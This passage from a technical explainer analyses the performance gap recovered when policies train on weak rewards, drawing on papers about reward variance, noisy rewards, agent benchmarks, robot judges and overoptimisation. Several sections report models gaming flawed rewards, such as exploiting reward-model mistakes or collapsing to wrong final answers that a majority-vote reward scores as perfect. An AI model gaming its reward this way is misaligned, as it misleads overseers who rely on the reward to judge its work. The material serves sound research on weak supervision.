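Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this with reward variance, which is how much the reward differs between the outputs that a policy is likely to produce. Suppose that a shopping agent buys one of two products, each half of the time. If the gold reward gives them 0.70 and 0.75, the variance is 0.025² = 0.000625. If a weak judge gives them 0.2 and 0.8, it is 0.3² = 0.09, which is 144 times as large. Both rewards rank the products correctly, but with the gold reward the better purchase stands out much less. (GRPO would cancel this particular difference, because it divides the rewards for each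 prompt by their standard deviation.)

Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement, and this bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. If the variance falls to an eighth of its value, for example, the bound doubles. This holds however accurate the reward is.

They tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter chat model for six epochs, or passes through the training prompts, with three runs for each reward. A high-quality reward model served as the gold reward, and five proxy reward models learned from its rankings of pairs of answers. The proxies differed in how many of their training prompts came with answers written by the initial policy. They also made a "flattened" version of the gold reward, which ranked answers in the same order as the original but with smaller differences between their scores. They put all the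 rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy in ranking the initial policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of prompts with the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Flattened gold reward | 0.111 | 100% |

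During the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the gold score more than training on the gold reward did. A PGR measured then, with the initial policy as the floor, would exceed 1. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxy and could fall. The flattened gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. After one epoch, the increase in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the initial policy's answers. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative sign is weak evidence about rewards in general.

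In further experiments, which of four public reward models worked best depended on the initial policy. A gold reward may therefore train one model faster than another, so after the same number of steps, one ceiling policy may be closer to its plateau than another.

### Errors that help

A flawed reward can also help in ways other than through high variance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correct reward can lead a policy to settle on mediocre outputs, and that a weak reward can prevent this by scoring those outputs too low.

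In the simplest case they analyse, each possible output has a number, called a logit, which rises as the output becomes more likely relative to the others. During training,

speed at which an output's logit rises = its probability × (its reward − the policy's current average reward)

They simulated a task in which the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. If the policy starts by producing the best output 1% of the time, the mediocre one 20% and the others 79%, its average reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.8 − 0.79 = −0.62. An output's logit rises at a speed equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That is 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre output and 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best one. The mediocre output's logit rises more than 17 times as fast because the policy produces that output more often. Once the mediocre output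 dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best output is then only 0.2 better than average and also very rare, so the policy nearly stops improving.

If a weak judge instead wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the average reward is −0.98. The best output's logit then rises at 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020, the mediocre output's logit falls slightly, and the policy moves straight towards the best output. Shang and colleagues proved that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough at the start. Their proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact knowledge of the average reward.

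The hard-soled sneakers in WebShop, which earn a reward of 0.75, may be an example. If a shopping agent often buys nearly suitable products, a judge that rejects all of them might train it better for a while than WebShop's own reward formula.

Other errors make little difference, such as those on outputs the policy almost never produces. An error that gives a bad output only a middling weak reward can still do harm, because training can stall at that output if the policy already produces it often. Shang and colleagues used these distinctions to improve the usual accuracy measure for reward models. The new version usually predicted gains in gold score better, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 in their main tests with 13 reward models and four language models. An experimenter still has to run the training to find out how good a weak reward is.

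### When the gold reward comes rarely and the weak reward comes often

Many agent tasks have a sparse gold reward, such as a single check at the end for whether the task succeeded. A weak judge can supply a dense reward by grading every step. The gold reward is more accurate, but the policy may rarely receive it.

If the initial policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and GRPO compares 16 attempts at a time, the chance that a group contains any success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. In all the other groups, every attempt earns the same reward, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports this problem with puzzles about graphs. The smaller models solved none in 16 attempts, so that part of the study used only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

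A gold run that hardly learns makes a poor ceiling. If it reaches 0.40 from a floor of 0.30, and a policy trained on the judge's step-by-step grades reaches 0.50, PGR is 2.0. This PGR combines the effects of reward accuracy and reward frequency. To separate them, the experimenter can train another policy on correct grades for every step. If that policy reaches 0.70, PGR relative to it is 0.50. When no correct step grades exist, the gold run and the judge-graded run can both start from a policy that sometimes succeeds, or train first on easier tasks.

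More frequent rewards can help or hinder learning. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once (an example of an instruction is to start the answer with a verb). One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In other cases, the model learned two instructions of unequal difficulty quickly with partial credit and failed with the all-or-nothing reward. An experimenter with enough compute should therefore train a ceiling policy on each form of the gold reward and keep the better one.

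### What a PGR above one means

If PGR is above 1, either the ceiling policy did not have the highest possible expected gold return on the given tasks, or chance favoured the weak-trained policy in the measurement. Which explanation is likely depends on how the experimenter made the ceiling policy.

When a policy trained by reinforcement learning is not a true ceiling, the usual causes are too little training, a poor recipe, or a gold reward that is sparse or has low variance. A policy can also do best on its training tasks but less well on held-out ones, so training on a flawed reward may produce better held-out performance by discouraging habits that don't transfer.

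Yuan and colleagues report several recoveries above 100%. They used models that another project had trained with GRPO as ceilings, so Yuan and colleagues did not match the settings of the two runs or tune the ceiling themselves. On AMC, a student trained on filtered solutions scored 62.5% and the ceiling model scored 57.5%, a recovery of 117%. That difference is two of the test's 40 problems. On MATH, a larger student scored 83.6% and its teacher scored 80.6%. The reported recovery of 187.5% implies a ceiling of 82.2%, only 1.6 points above the teacher, so this is another extreme value produced by a very small gap.

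A ceiling can also come from preference training, often through a reward model trained on correct judgements of which of two attempts is better. Such a reward model can still make mistakes. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, all five proxies were trained on correct rankings, yet they ranked at most 66% of the pairs of the initial policy's answers correctly. A PGR above 1 may then mean that the ceiling policy exploited its reward model's mistakes. The experimenter can check this by comparing the ceiling policy with a policy trained directly on the gold reward.

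The third common method is to fine-tune the strong model on recorded episodes from an expert. The ceiling is then the score of the model's copy of the expert, which may be lower than the expert's own score. If the floor is 0.30 and the expert scores 0.80, the copy 0.60 and the weak-trained policy 0.65, PGR is 0.35/0.30 = 1.17, even though the weak-trained policy scores well below the expert. The ceiling that an agent beat on ScienceWorld in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* was of this type.

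Cheng and colleagues' theory suggests why imitation can set a low ceiling. In their model, reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that leads to correct answers in training, while imitation strengthens only the strategies the expert happened to use. The effect of imitation also depends on how similar the expert and the student are. When they fine-tuned a Gemma model on mathematics solutions written by a Qwen model, the Gemma model got worse on every kind of non-mathematical task they tested. A Qwen student trained on the same solutions got worse on many but improved on some.

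Imitation can give a higher ceiling than reinforcement learning. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, it worked better for weaker models, and with 2,000 examples it matched the reasoning performance that reinforcement learning reached with 20,000. Reinforcement learning did better with larger models and richer data. Two studies that use different kinds of ceiling may therefore report different PGRs for equally good weak supervision.

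Capping a PGR at 1 would hide the problem with the ceiling. Continuing to train the weak-trained policy on the gold reward is more informative. Suppose the floor is 0.30, the gold run got stuck at 0.45 and the weak-trained policy scored 0.50, for a PGR of 1.33. If further training on the gold reward lifts the weak-trained policy to 0.65, the strong model could clearly do better than the original ceiling, and the PGR relative to the new ceiling is 0.20/0.35 = 0.57. The new ceiling starts from a different policy and has had more training, so the experimenter should report both ceilings and how each was made.

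## What do published agent experiments show when the ratio is computed?

Few agent experiments report a floor, a weak-trained score and a ceiling for the same tasks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* does so for three environments. With the weak agent as the floor, its average rewards give PGRs from 0.54 to 1.08. These are high recoveries, but the environment's score determined what the student learned from the weak agent, so the supervision was only partly weak.

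### Learning from a weaker agent's attempts

The weak model in this study is Llama-2-7B and the strong one is Llama-2-13B. They act in WebShop, ScienceWorld and AlfWorld, a simulation of household tasks. Training the student takes four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune the weak model on recordings of an expert doing the tasks.
2. The resulting weak agent attempts each training task several times, with varied sampling settings so that the attempts differ. The environment gives every attempt a score between 0 and 1.
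3. A program merges the attempts at each task into a tree. Attempts that start with the same actions share a branch, which splits where their actions first differ.
4. The strong model learns from the trees, either through preferences or through search.

The preference method compares how attempts continue after they diverge. Two WebShop attempts might open the same pair of sneakers, after which one selects the requested colour and the other buys the default colour. The first earns a higher score, so training makes its continuation more likely relative to the other. The method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model.

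The search method looks for one good path through each tree. It repeatedly traces a path from the start of the tree to an end point, favouring branches with high average scores but also trying ones it has rarely visited. It then follows the branch with the highest average score at every split, and the strong model learns to imitate that path.

The ceiling policy is also a Llama-2-13B, trained first to imitate the expert recordings and then with DPO. In each DPO pair, the expert's attempt is preferred over the model's own. The scores below are average rewards multiplied by 100.

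| Policy | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent (7B, expert recordings) | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Supervised strong agent (13B, expert recordings) | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Student, tree preferences | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Student, tree search | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling policy | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

The PGRs in the next table are calculations from these scores and do not appear in the paper.

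| Student and floor | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree preferences, weak agent as floor | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Tree search, weak agent as floor | 0.88 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Tree preferences, supervised strong agent as floor | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Tree search, supervised strong agent as floor | 0.81 | 1.39 | 0.80 |

Much of the recovery attributed to the weak agent comes from the size of the student. The supervised strong agent, which never saw the weak agent's attempts, already has a PGR of 0.35 on WebShop, 0.79 on ScienceWorld and 0.47 on AlfWorld. The weak agent's attempts therefore account for only about 0.11 of the 0.90 that tree preferences achieved on ScienceWorld.

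The supervised strong agent would be the obvious floor if the student had started from it, but the description of the two methods doesn't make clear whether training began there or with the pretrained model. In either case, the lower two rows show how much better the student performed than the same model trained only on expert recordings.

The paper reports a recovery of "up to 39.4%", which matches none of these ratios. The figure probably comes from a ScienceWorld run in a sensitivity test, though the paper does not show its calculation. That run scored 54.9, and with the supervised strong agent as the floor, (54.9 − 53.6) / (56.9 − 53.6) = 39.4%.

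### Success rates above the ceiling

The study also reports success rates for two of the environments. On WebShop, the weak agent reached 87.0%, tree preferences 97.0%, tree search 99.0% and the ceiling policy 96.5%. With the weak agent as the floor, PGR is 1.05 for tree preferences and 1.26 for tree search, compared with 0.54 and 0.88 when computed from average reward. The test set has 200 tasks, so tree preferences beat the ceiling policy by only one task.

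These success rates cannot follow WebShop's original definition, which counts only purchases with a perfect reward of 1. Under that definition, an agent that succeeds on 87% of tasks has an average reward of at least 87, yet the weak agent's average is 47.1. "Success" here may mean that the agent finished the task by buying something. This reading fits an example in the paper, which describes a purchase with a reward of 0.5 as a successful completion. If so, the ratios above 1 show that the students finished tasks slightly more often than the ceiling policy, not that they bought better products.

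On ScienceWorld, tree search beat the ceiling on both metrics, but this result depends on how many of the weak agent's attempts went into each tree. With five attempts the student scored 57.6, with six 58.2 and with seven 54.9, which correspond to PGRs of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.87. The headline result uses six attempts, and a developer without gold scores would have had no obvious way to know that six was best.

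The researchers also trained a Llama-2-70B student, and tree search again beat imitation of expert recordings, by 4.5 to 5.3 points compared with 4.6 to 6.0 for the 13B student. They report no ceiling for the 70B student, so its PGR is unknown.

### How much of this supervision was weak?

The weak agent supplied the actions, but the environment's score determined which ones counted as good, and that score is the same gold reward that later measures the result. Suppose a weak agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts at a task and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of six attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%, so selecting by the environment's score would almost always yield a good demonstration from an agent that usually fails. Real attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reasons, so the benefit would be smaller, but it can still be large. Yuan and colleagues'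 filter on correct answers worked in much the same way.

Attempts share a path in the tree only for as long as their actions match from the start, so every complete path is a sequence of actions that the weak agent took in some attempt. Tree search therefore chooses among recorded attempts using gold scores.

The ceiling policy, by contrast, learned to prefer expert attempts to its own, which doesn't require the environment's score. The student had access to gold information that the ceiling policy did not use, which may be why the student did better on ScienceWorld.

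*Failure Trajectories* also reports a comparison in which the supervised strong agent learned from preferences between its own attempts. It scored 52.0 on WebShop, 54.9 on ScienceWorld and 53.7 on AlfWorld, all below tree search on the weak agent's attempts. However, the two runs differ both in which agent made the attempts and in how the student learned from them. Running tree search on the strong agent's own attempts would show whether the weak agent contributed anything the strong one could not have found itself.

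A theorem in the paper is meant to explain why imperfect attempts can be enough. According to the theorem, the student trained on tree preferences scores as well as some better policy, minus an error that shrinks as the number of preference pairs grows. The theorem assumes that this better policy exists, outscores the supervised strong agent and ranks every training pair correctly. Under those assumptions, the student can outscore the supervised strong agent given enough pairs, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to outscore the ceiling policy.

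The student also learned offline from a fixed set of recordings, so it could not shift towards new behaviour that a weak judge overrates. A high PGR in this study is therefore little evidence that a weak reward would remain reliable in online training.

### Online training with less reliable rewards

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* uses online reinforcement learning, but on reasoning problems rather than agent tasks. The researchers gave the model very few training problems, replaced some of the correct answers with wrong ones, or based the reward on the model's own outputs.

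For scarce data, the published tables allow a ratio similar to PGR. The researchers trained each model on 8 problems and, separately, on a much larger set (2,048 problems in mathematics and science). Both runs used correct rewards. The tables give the gain from 8 problems up to the point where the training reward had levelled off, and the difference between the two runs at that same step. With the initial policy as the floor and the larger run as the ceiling,

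PGR = gain from 8 problems / (gain from 8 problems + lead of the larger run)

A negative lead means the larger run was behind. SCP-Hard is a set of 50 difficult science questions, and Largest Island is a grid puzzle.

| Model, training domain and test | Step | Gain from 8 problems | Gain of larger run at that step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics, MATH-500 | 302 | 29.7 | 27.7 | 1.07 |
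| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics, MATH-500 | 55 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 1.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, science, SCP-Hard | 268 | 14.5 | 15.3 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, science, SCP-Hard | 61 | 1.8 | 7.7 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, graph puzzles, Largest Island | 151 | 19.8 | 8.9 | 2.22 |

These ratios are also calculated from published gains, and some are misleading because their ceilings come from unfinished runs. On MATH-500, the Llama model has a higher ratio than the Qwen model, although it gained about a third as much. Its training reward levelled off so early that the larger run had barely started at the point of comparison. According to the researchers, the Llama models needed at least 512 problems to generalise meaningfully. In the puzzle example, the ratio is as high as 2.22 because the larger run had gained little by step 151.

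### Wrong answers and self-generated rewards

To create noisy rewards, the researchers took a training set of up to 2,048 problems and changed the answer key for a fixed share of them. For each of those problems, they sampled 96 answers from the model and marked its most common wrong answer as correct. This is a harsher test than random errors would be, because the model already gives that answer fairly often and would rarely give a random one, so the errors are rewarded more often.

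With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did about as well on the tests as with correct rewards. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%. The Llama models began to deteriorate in those subjects at 50%, as did the Qwen model on graph puzzles. The study presents these results as curves, which can't be read precisely enough to calculate a reliable PGR, but the curves suggest a value near 1 in most cases at 30% noise. At 70%, PGR would still be high for some combinations of model and subject and much lower for others.

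The two rewards that used no answer key were far less reliable. Majority voting has the model answer each question 16 times and counts the most common answer as correct. It produced lasting improvement only for the Qwen model with extra pretraining on mathematics. Self-certainty rewards the model for assigning high probabilities to the words it writes, and training on it eventually ruined performance in every setting.

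In one of the failures, the model earned the full weak reward for answers that a gold reward would mark wrong. A Qwen2.5-3B model trained on science questions with majority voting improved at first and then collapsed after about 500 steps. In two examples from step 846, it reached the correct result in its working but gave 0 as its final answer. One question asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, and the model's working contained the correct 68.4 grams. All its attempts agreed on 0, so the weak reward was the maximum of 1. With the initial policy as the floor, PGR could have been positive early in this run and negative at the end.

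### What a levelling reward curve indicates

In all three settings, models whose training reward rose slowly tended to do better than models whose reward levelled off quickly. The researchers interpret a slow rise as a sign that the model is learning methods it can use on other problems, and a quick rise as a sign of memorisation. In the runs with 8 problems, training after the reward had levelled off usually added less than 4 points to a test score. If the same pattern held in an agent experiment, training on the weak reward past that point would be unlikely to raise PGR much.

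The reward curve is a warning sign, but it can't replace a gold score, because the reward also rose in the majority-vote runs that collapsed and in the Llama runs with mostly wrong answers.

The difference between the models had more to do with whether their written reasoning supported their final answers than with how varied their solutions were. In mathematics, many of the Llama model's correct answers came with reasoning that did not justify them, as judged by another language model. The researchers also tested variety, on the theory that a model with few different ideas would run out of things to learn, but the Llama model gave more varied solutions than the Qwen models and still generalised less well.

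They then tried to change this property in Llama-3.2-3B before reinforcement learning. They pretrained some versions further on 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text. They also fine-tuned versions on 43,500 mathematics problems, with either full reasoning or final solutions only. They tested every version with 8 problems, with 70% wrong answers, and with majority voting.

The version with both the extra pretraining and the full reasoning did best in all three tests. The version with full reasoning but no extra pretraining improved modestly with 8 problems and with majority voting, but not meaningfully with noisy rewards. The standard instruction-tuned Llama model either did not improve or got worse in each test. The outcome therefore depended on the initial policy, even when the weak rewards were identical.

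### Robots with a learned judge

Experiments on robots are closer to the case of an agent that trains online on a flawed reward. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained policies that move a robot arm in response to a camera image and an instruction. Some of the experiments use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks. The simulator can check whether the robot succeeded, and that check can serve as the gold reward.

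Zhang and colleagues trained a judge, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on the simulator's gold verdicts. The judge is given 50 frames from an attempt and classifies whether the robot completed the task. It does this five times, and the majority verdict becomes the reward. Because of this training, the judge's accuracy reflects how well a model can reproduce correct verdicts it has learned from. A supervisor trained without them might do much worse.

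They trained policies both in the simulator and in a "world model", which generates video of what would happen if the robot made certain movements. The judge needed separate training for the generated videos because they look different. To train it, they ran the same movements in the simulator and the world model, then paired the generated video with the simulator's verdict. They found that the resulting rewards were good enough for training but noisy, and that stability varied by task.

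To isolate the judge's effect, both policies have to be trained in the simulator, one with the judge's verdict as the reward and the other with the simulator's own check. Using the simulator-trained policy as the ceiling and the policy trained in the world model as the weak-trained one would mix the judge's effect with that of errors in the generated video, which only the second policy has to cope with. The described setup also uses a learned judge in both cases.

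For real robots, there was no simulator to provide verdicts. The judge was an off-the-shelf vision-language model with 72 billion parameters, which received 20 frames and written criteria for success. The policies trained in the world model and then attempted four tasks on a real arm, such as pulling a tissue out of a box. No policy trained on correct verdicts is available as a ceiling, but success rates cannot exceed 100%. This gives a lower bound on PGR when the weak reward improved the policy:

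PGR ≥ (weak-trained score − initial score) / (100 − initial score)

| Policy | Success before | Success after | PGR is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter (0.5B) | 35.8% | 60.4% | 0.38 |
| Pi0.5 (3B) | 52.1% | 82.1% | 0.63 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (7B) | 35.4% | 62.9% | 0.43 |

If correct verdicts would have brought Pi0.5 to 90%, for example, its PGR would be 30.0/37.9 = 0.79. Apart from measurement noise, the bound holds for any ceiling above the initial score. It is most informative when the trained policy succeeds most of the time. In a separate test in the SimplerEnv simulator, the same three kinds of policy improved by 17.7, 12.1 and 5.9 points, giving bounds of only 0.23, 0.20 and 0.08. Those policies may have recovered little of the gap, or the best achievable score may have been far below 100%.

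### Coding agents with a smaller model as judge

*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford student project by Park, trains agents online with a weak judge but lacks two of the scores that PGR requires. Llama agents with 8 billion parameters discussed coding problems and submitted programs. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model read the discussion and the code and gave a reward between 0 and 1, without seeing the tests that determined whether the code worked. Each setup was trained five times and evaluated on 50 new problems.

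Park varied how teams of three agents shared the reward. When every agent received the judge's full score, the final code passed the tests on 50% of the problems, and the judge's average reward was 0.75. When each agent's reward depended on how much its own contribution changed the judge's score, the pass rate was 60% and the average reward was 0.63. The difference in pass rates is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

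The judge's scores were a poor indicator of whether code worked. Across 1,000 evaluations, the judge gave working code an average score of 0.73 and failing code an average of 0.61. In 40.5% of all evaluations, the code failed but scored at least 0.5, while in only 1.3% the code worked but scored below 0.5.

A large difference between the judge's reward and the true pass rate shows that the judge is too generous, but it does not measure how much useful skill the agents gained. That depends on their pass rate before training, which the project does not report, and on what they could have learned from the tests. If the initial pass rate had been 55% and training on the tests had raised it to 65%, a final rate of 60% would give a PGR of 0.5, and a final rate of 50% would give −0.5. With an initial rate of 40% and the same ceiling, the two PGRs would be 0.8 and 0.4. The project's software already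 ran the tests after every training episode and recorded the results, so a run to measure the ceiling would have needed only a different reward.

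## Does the ratio survive a change of reward scale or of stopping point?

PGR stays the same if an experimenter changes the units of the gold reward or shifts its zero point. Most other changes to the scores affect it, and so does the choice of when to stop training.

### Units and zero points cancel

Let F be the floor, W the weak-trained score and C the ceiling score. Multiplying all three by a positive constant a and then adding a constant b gives

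((aW + b) − (aF + b)) / ((aC + b) − (aF + b)) = a(W − F) / a(C − F) = (W − F) / (C − F)

The b's cancel in the subtractions and a cancels in the division, so PGR is the same whether WebShop's reward runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. It also stays the same if a gold judge overrates every policy by 5 points.

The proxy gap, a common warning sign of exploitation, lacks this property. It is the average weak reward minus the average gold reward. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that this gap depends on the units and zero of the weak reward. Subtracting the initial policy's gap removes the effect of the zero but not that of the units.

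The proof covers the scores of policies that have finished training. Rescaling the reward before training can lead to a different policy, because many algorithms make larger updates when rewards are larger. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single agent on 57 Atari games. The agent's median human-normalised score was 59.7% when they clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, but 0.3% with the games' original rewards, which differ greatly in size. If badly scaled rewards lower the performance of a gold run, rescaling the scores afterwards will not correct the ceiling.

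### Bonuses for every step

Multiplying each reward in an episode by a constant multiplies the return by the same constant, but adding a constant to each reward raises the return by that constant times the number of steps. Designers often add such a term, for example to reward a robot for staying upright or to penalise an agent for being slow.

In the table, the better policies finish the task in fewer steps.

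| Score | Floor (20 steps) | Weak-trained (10 steps) | Ceiling (5 steps) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| With a penalty of 0.01 per step | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| With a bonus of 0.01 per step | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| With a bonus of 0.02 per step | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| With a bonus of 0.03 per step | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 2.00 |

A bonus of 0.01 adds 0.20 to the floor but only 0.05 to the ceiling, so PGR falls from 0.50 to 0.40. With a bonus of 0.03, the ceiling is below the floor, and the ratio of 2.00 means nothing. If T is the average number of steps and c the bonus,

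new PGR = ((W − F) + c(T_W − T_F)) / ((C − F) + c(T_C − T_F))

PGR would stay at 0.50 only if the weak-trained policy saved exactly half as many steps as the ceiling policy, which means taking 12.5 steps instead of 10.

Discounting has a similar effect. Many algorithms multiply each reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step before it arrives. With a factor of 0.95 and a single reward at the end of each episode, the same three policies have a PGR of 0.44. The experimenter can avoid both problems by measuring the undiscounted gold return and leaving out any bonus added only to help training.

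### Thresholds, ratings and averages

A success threshold can change PGR even more. Suppose the three policies earn 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 on every task. With a threshold of 0.40, their success rates are 0%, 100% and 100%, so PGR is 1. With a threshold of 0.60, the rates are 0%, 0% and 100%, so PGR is 0. Real rewards vary from task to task, which reduces the effect, but average reward and success rate still gave quite different ratios in the WebShop results. A threshold suits tasks that are worthless unless complete, such as writing a software patch that has to pass all its tests. The experimenter should choose the threshold before seeing the results.

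Elo ratings bend the scale in another way. They summarise the results of pairwise comparisons, such as which of two stories a judge prefers. In the usual model, the probability that policy i beats policy j is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

where R is a policy's rating. If the floor, the weak-trained policy and the ceiling policy have ratings of 0, 200 and 400, PGR is 0.50. Their expected win rates against the floor policy are 50%, 76% and 91%, which gives 0.63. Against the ceiling policy they are 9%, 24% and 50%, which gives 0.37. All three ratios describe the same policies and the same judge.

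Adding a constant to every Elo rating doesn't change the PGR, but all three ratings must come from the same set of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of language-model judges. One pairing of a 4-billion-parameter policy with a judge of the same size peaked at 961 in one set of comparisons and 1,488 in another, so a PGR that took its floor from one set and its ceiling from the other would be meaningless.

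Mixing measurements from different versions of a judge causes the same problem. If a new version gives every policy 0.10 more than the old one, returns of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 become 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, and PGR is still 0.50. But an experimenter who reuses the old floor of 0.30 will calculate (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.60. This can easily happen when the judge is a commercial model that its provider updates.

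Averages over several tasks depend on the scale of each one. On one task, the three scores might be 0, 0.8 and 1, for a PGR of 0.80. On another, which counts points, they might be 0, 200 and 1,000, for a PGR of 0.20. If the experimenter averages the raw scores first, PGR is 0.20, because the second task has almost all the points. If that task counted its points in thousands, the pooled PGR would be 0.50. In general,

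pooled PGR = sum of (gap × PGR) over tasks / sum of gaps over tasks

where a task's gap is its ceiling minus its floor. Calculating PGR for each task and then averaging removes the dependence on units, but a task with a tiny gap can then dominate the result. A median is less sensitive to such tasks. Even when every task has a score between 0 and 1, pooling gives more weight to the tasks on which correct supervision helps most. That may be what the experimenter wants, but it is a choice that a paper should state.

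### Why the reward in a training log drifts

Training logs are a poor source for the three scores, because the scale of a logged reward often changes during a run.

One cause is running normalisation, which keeps the numbers that an algorithm learns from within a convenient range. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* introduced a widely used version called Pop-Art. Many reinforcement learning agents contain a network that predicts future returns, and Pop-Art rescales the targets of that network:

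1. It keeps a running estimate of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of recent returns.
2. The network learns to predict the normalised return, (return − μ) / σ.
3. Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art adjusts the last layer of the network so that its predictions in the original units stay the same.

Suppose μ is 10 and σ is 5, so a return of 20 has a normalised value of 2. After the policy improves, μ might be 20 and σ 10, so the same return has a normalised value of 0. Pop-Art adjusts the last layer so that the network still predicts 20 for the same situation.

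Fixed constants would not work as well, because the returns change as the agent learns. In the Atari experiments of Hessel and colleagues, the running mean exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never rose above 15 in Bowling. Within Crazy Climber alone, the statistics changed by several orders of magnitude during training.

Returns normalised with a running mean are useless for calculating PGR. The mean follows the current policy, so the average normalised return stays close to zero however much the policy improves, and PGR would be roughly 0/0.

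Clipping keeps the reward scale fixed but changes what the reward measures. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, which clipping reduces to 1. An agent that learns from clipped rewards tries to collect rewards often, whether large or small, so its clipped return can go up while its game score goes down.

Retraining the reward model also causes drift. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers repeatedly collect new judgements, train a new reward model on them and then train the policy further. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi found in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) that the policy tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes less over successive rounds. But a reward model that learns only from comparisons has an arbitrary zero, since adding a constant to all its scores leaves every comparison unchanged. A score of 2.0 from one round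 may therefore represent better or worse work than a score of 1.5 from the next.

The mix of tasks can also change during training. Suppose a policy succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and the share of easy tasks falls from three quarters to one quarter. Its average success rate drops from 65% to 35% even if the policy stays the same.

The solution for measurement is to save checkpoints and score them all with one frozen gold evaluator on one fixed set of tasks. The evaluator's units and zero then cancel, and the training reward can change as often as the developer likes. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with a reward that changed at every step. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a language model to judge each answer against a list of criteria, and left a random part of the list out of the reward at each training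 step. Every 20 steps, they had both the training judge and a stronger gold judge score answers to the same questions against the full list.

A frozen evaluator can still make mistakes, and these cancel only if they affect all three policies equally. The gold evaluator of Raychev and colleagues was a 32-billion-parameter model that agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories. In one setting it gave a high rating to a policy that began 94% of its stories with the same line. It also usually favoured policies trained with one kind of judge over those trained with another, but when a different language model compared their outputs, the favoured kind won only 42 of 80 comparisons. If an environment has its own success check, that is usually a safer gold reward than a learned evaluator.

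### How recovery rises and then falls

Even with a stable gold reward, PGR depends on how long the policy trains. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the gold score changes as a policy trains on a flawed reward. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons it had labeled, and used these as weak rewards. They then trained a chat model on each weak reward with PPO.

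They measured the amount of training by how far the policy had moved from the initial policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over outputs y that the trained policy π produces

where π(y) is the probability of an output under the trained policy and π₀(y) its probability under the initial policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the initial policy buys each of two products half of the time and the trained policy buys them 90% and 10% of the time, KL is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2) = 0.37 nats. For an agent, y is a whole episode. The environment's own probabilities cancel, and the contributions of the agent's actions add up. Ten independent choices like this one would give 3.7 nats.

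With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

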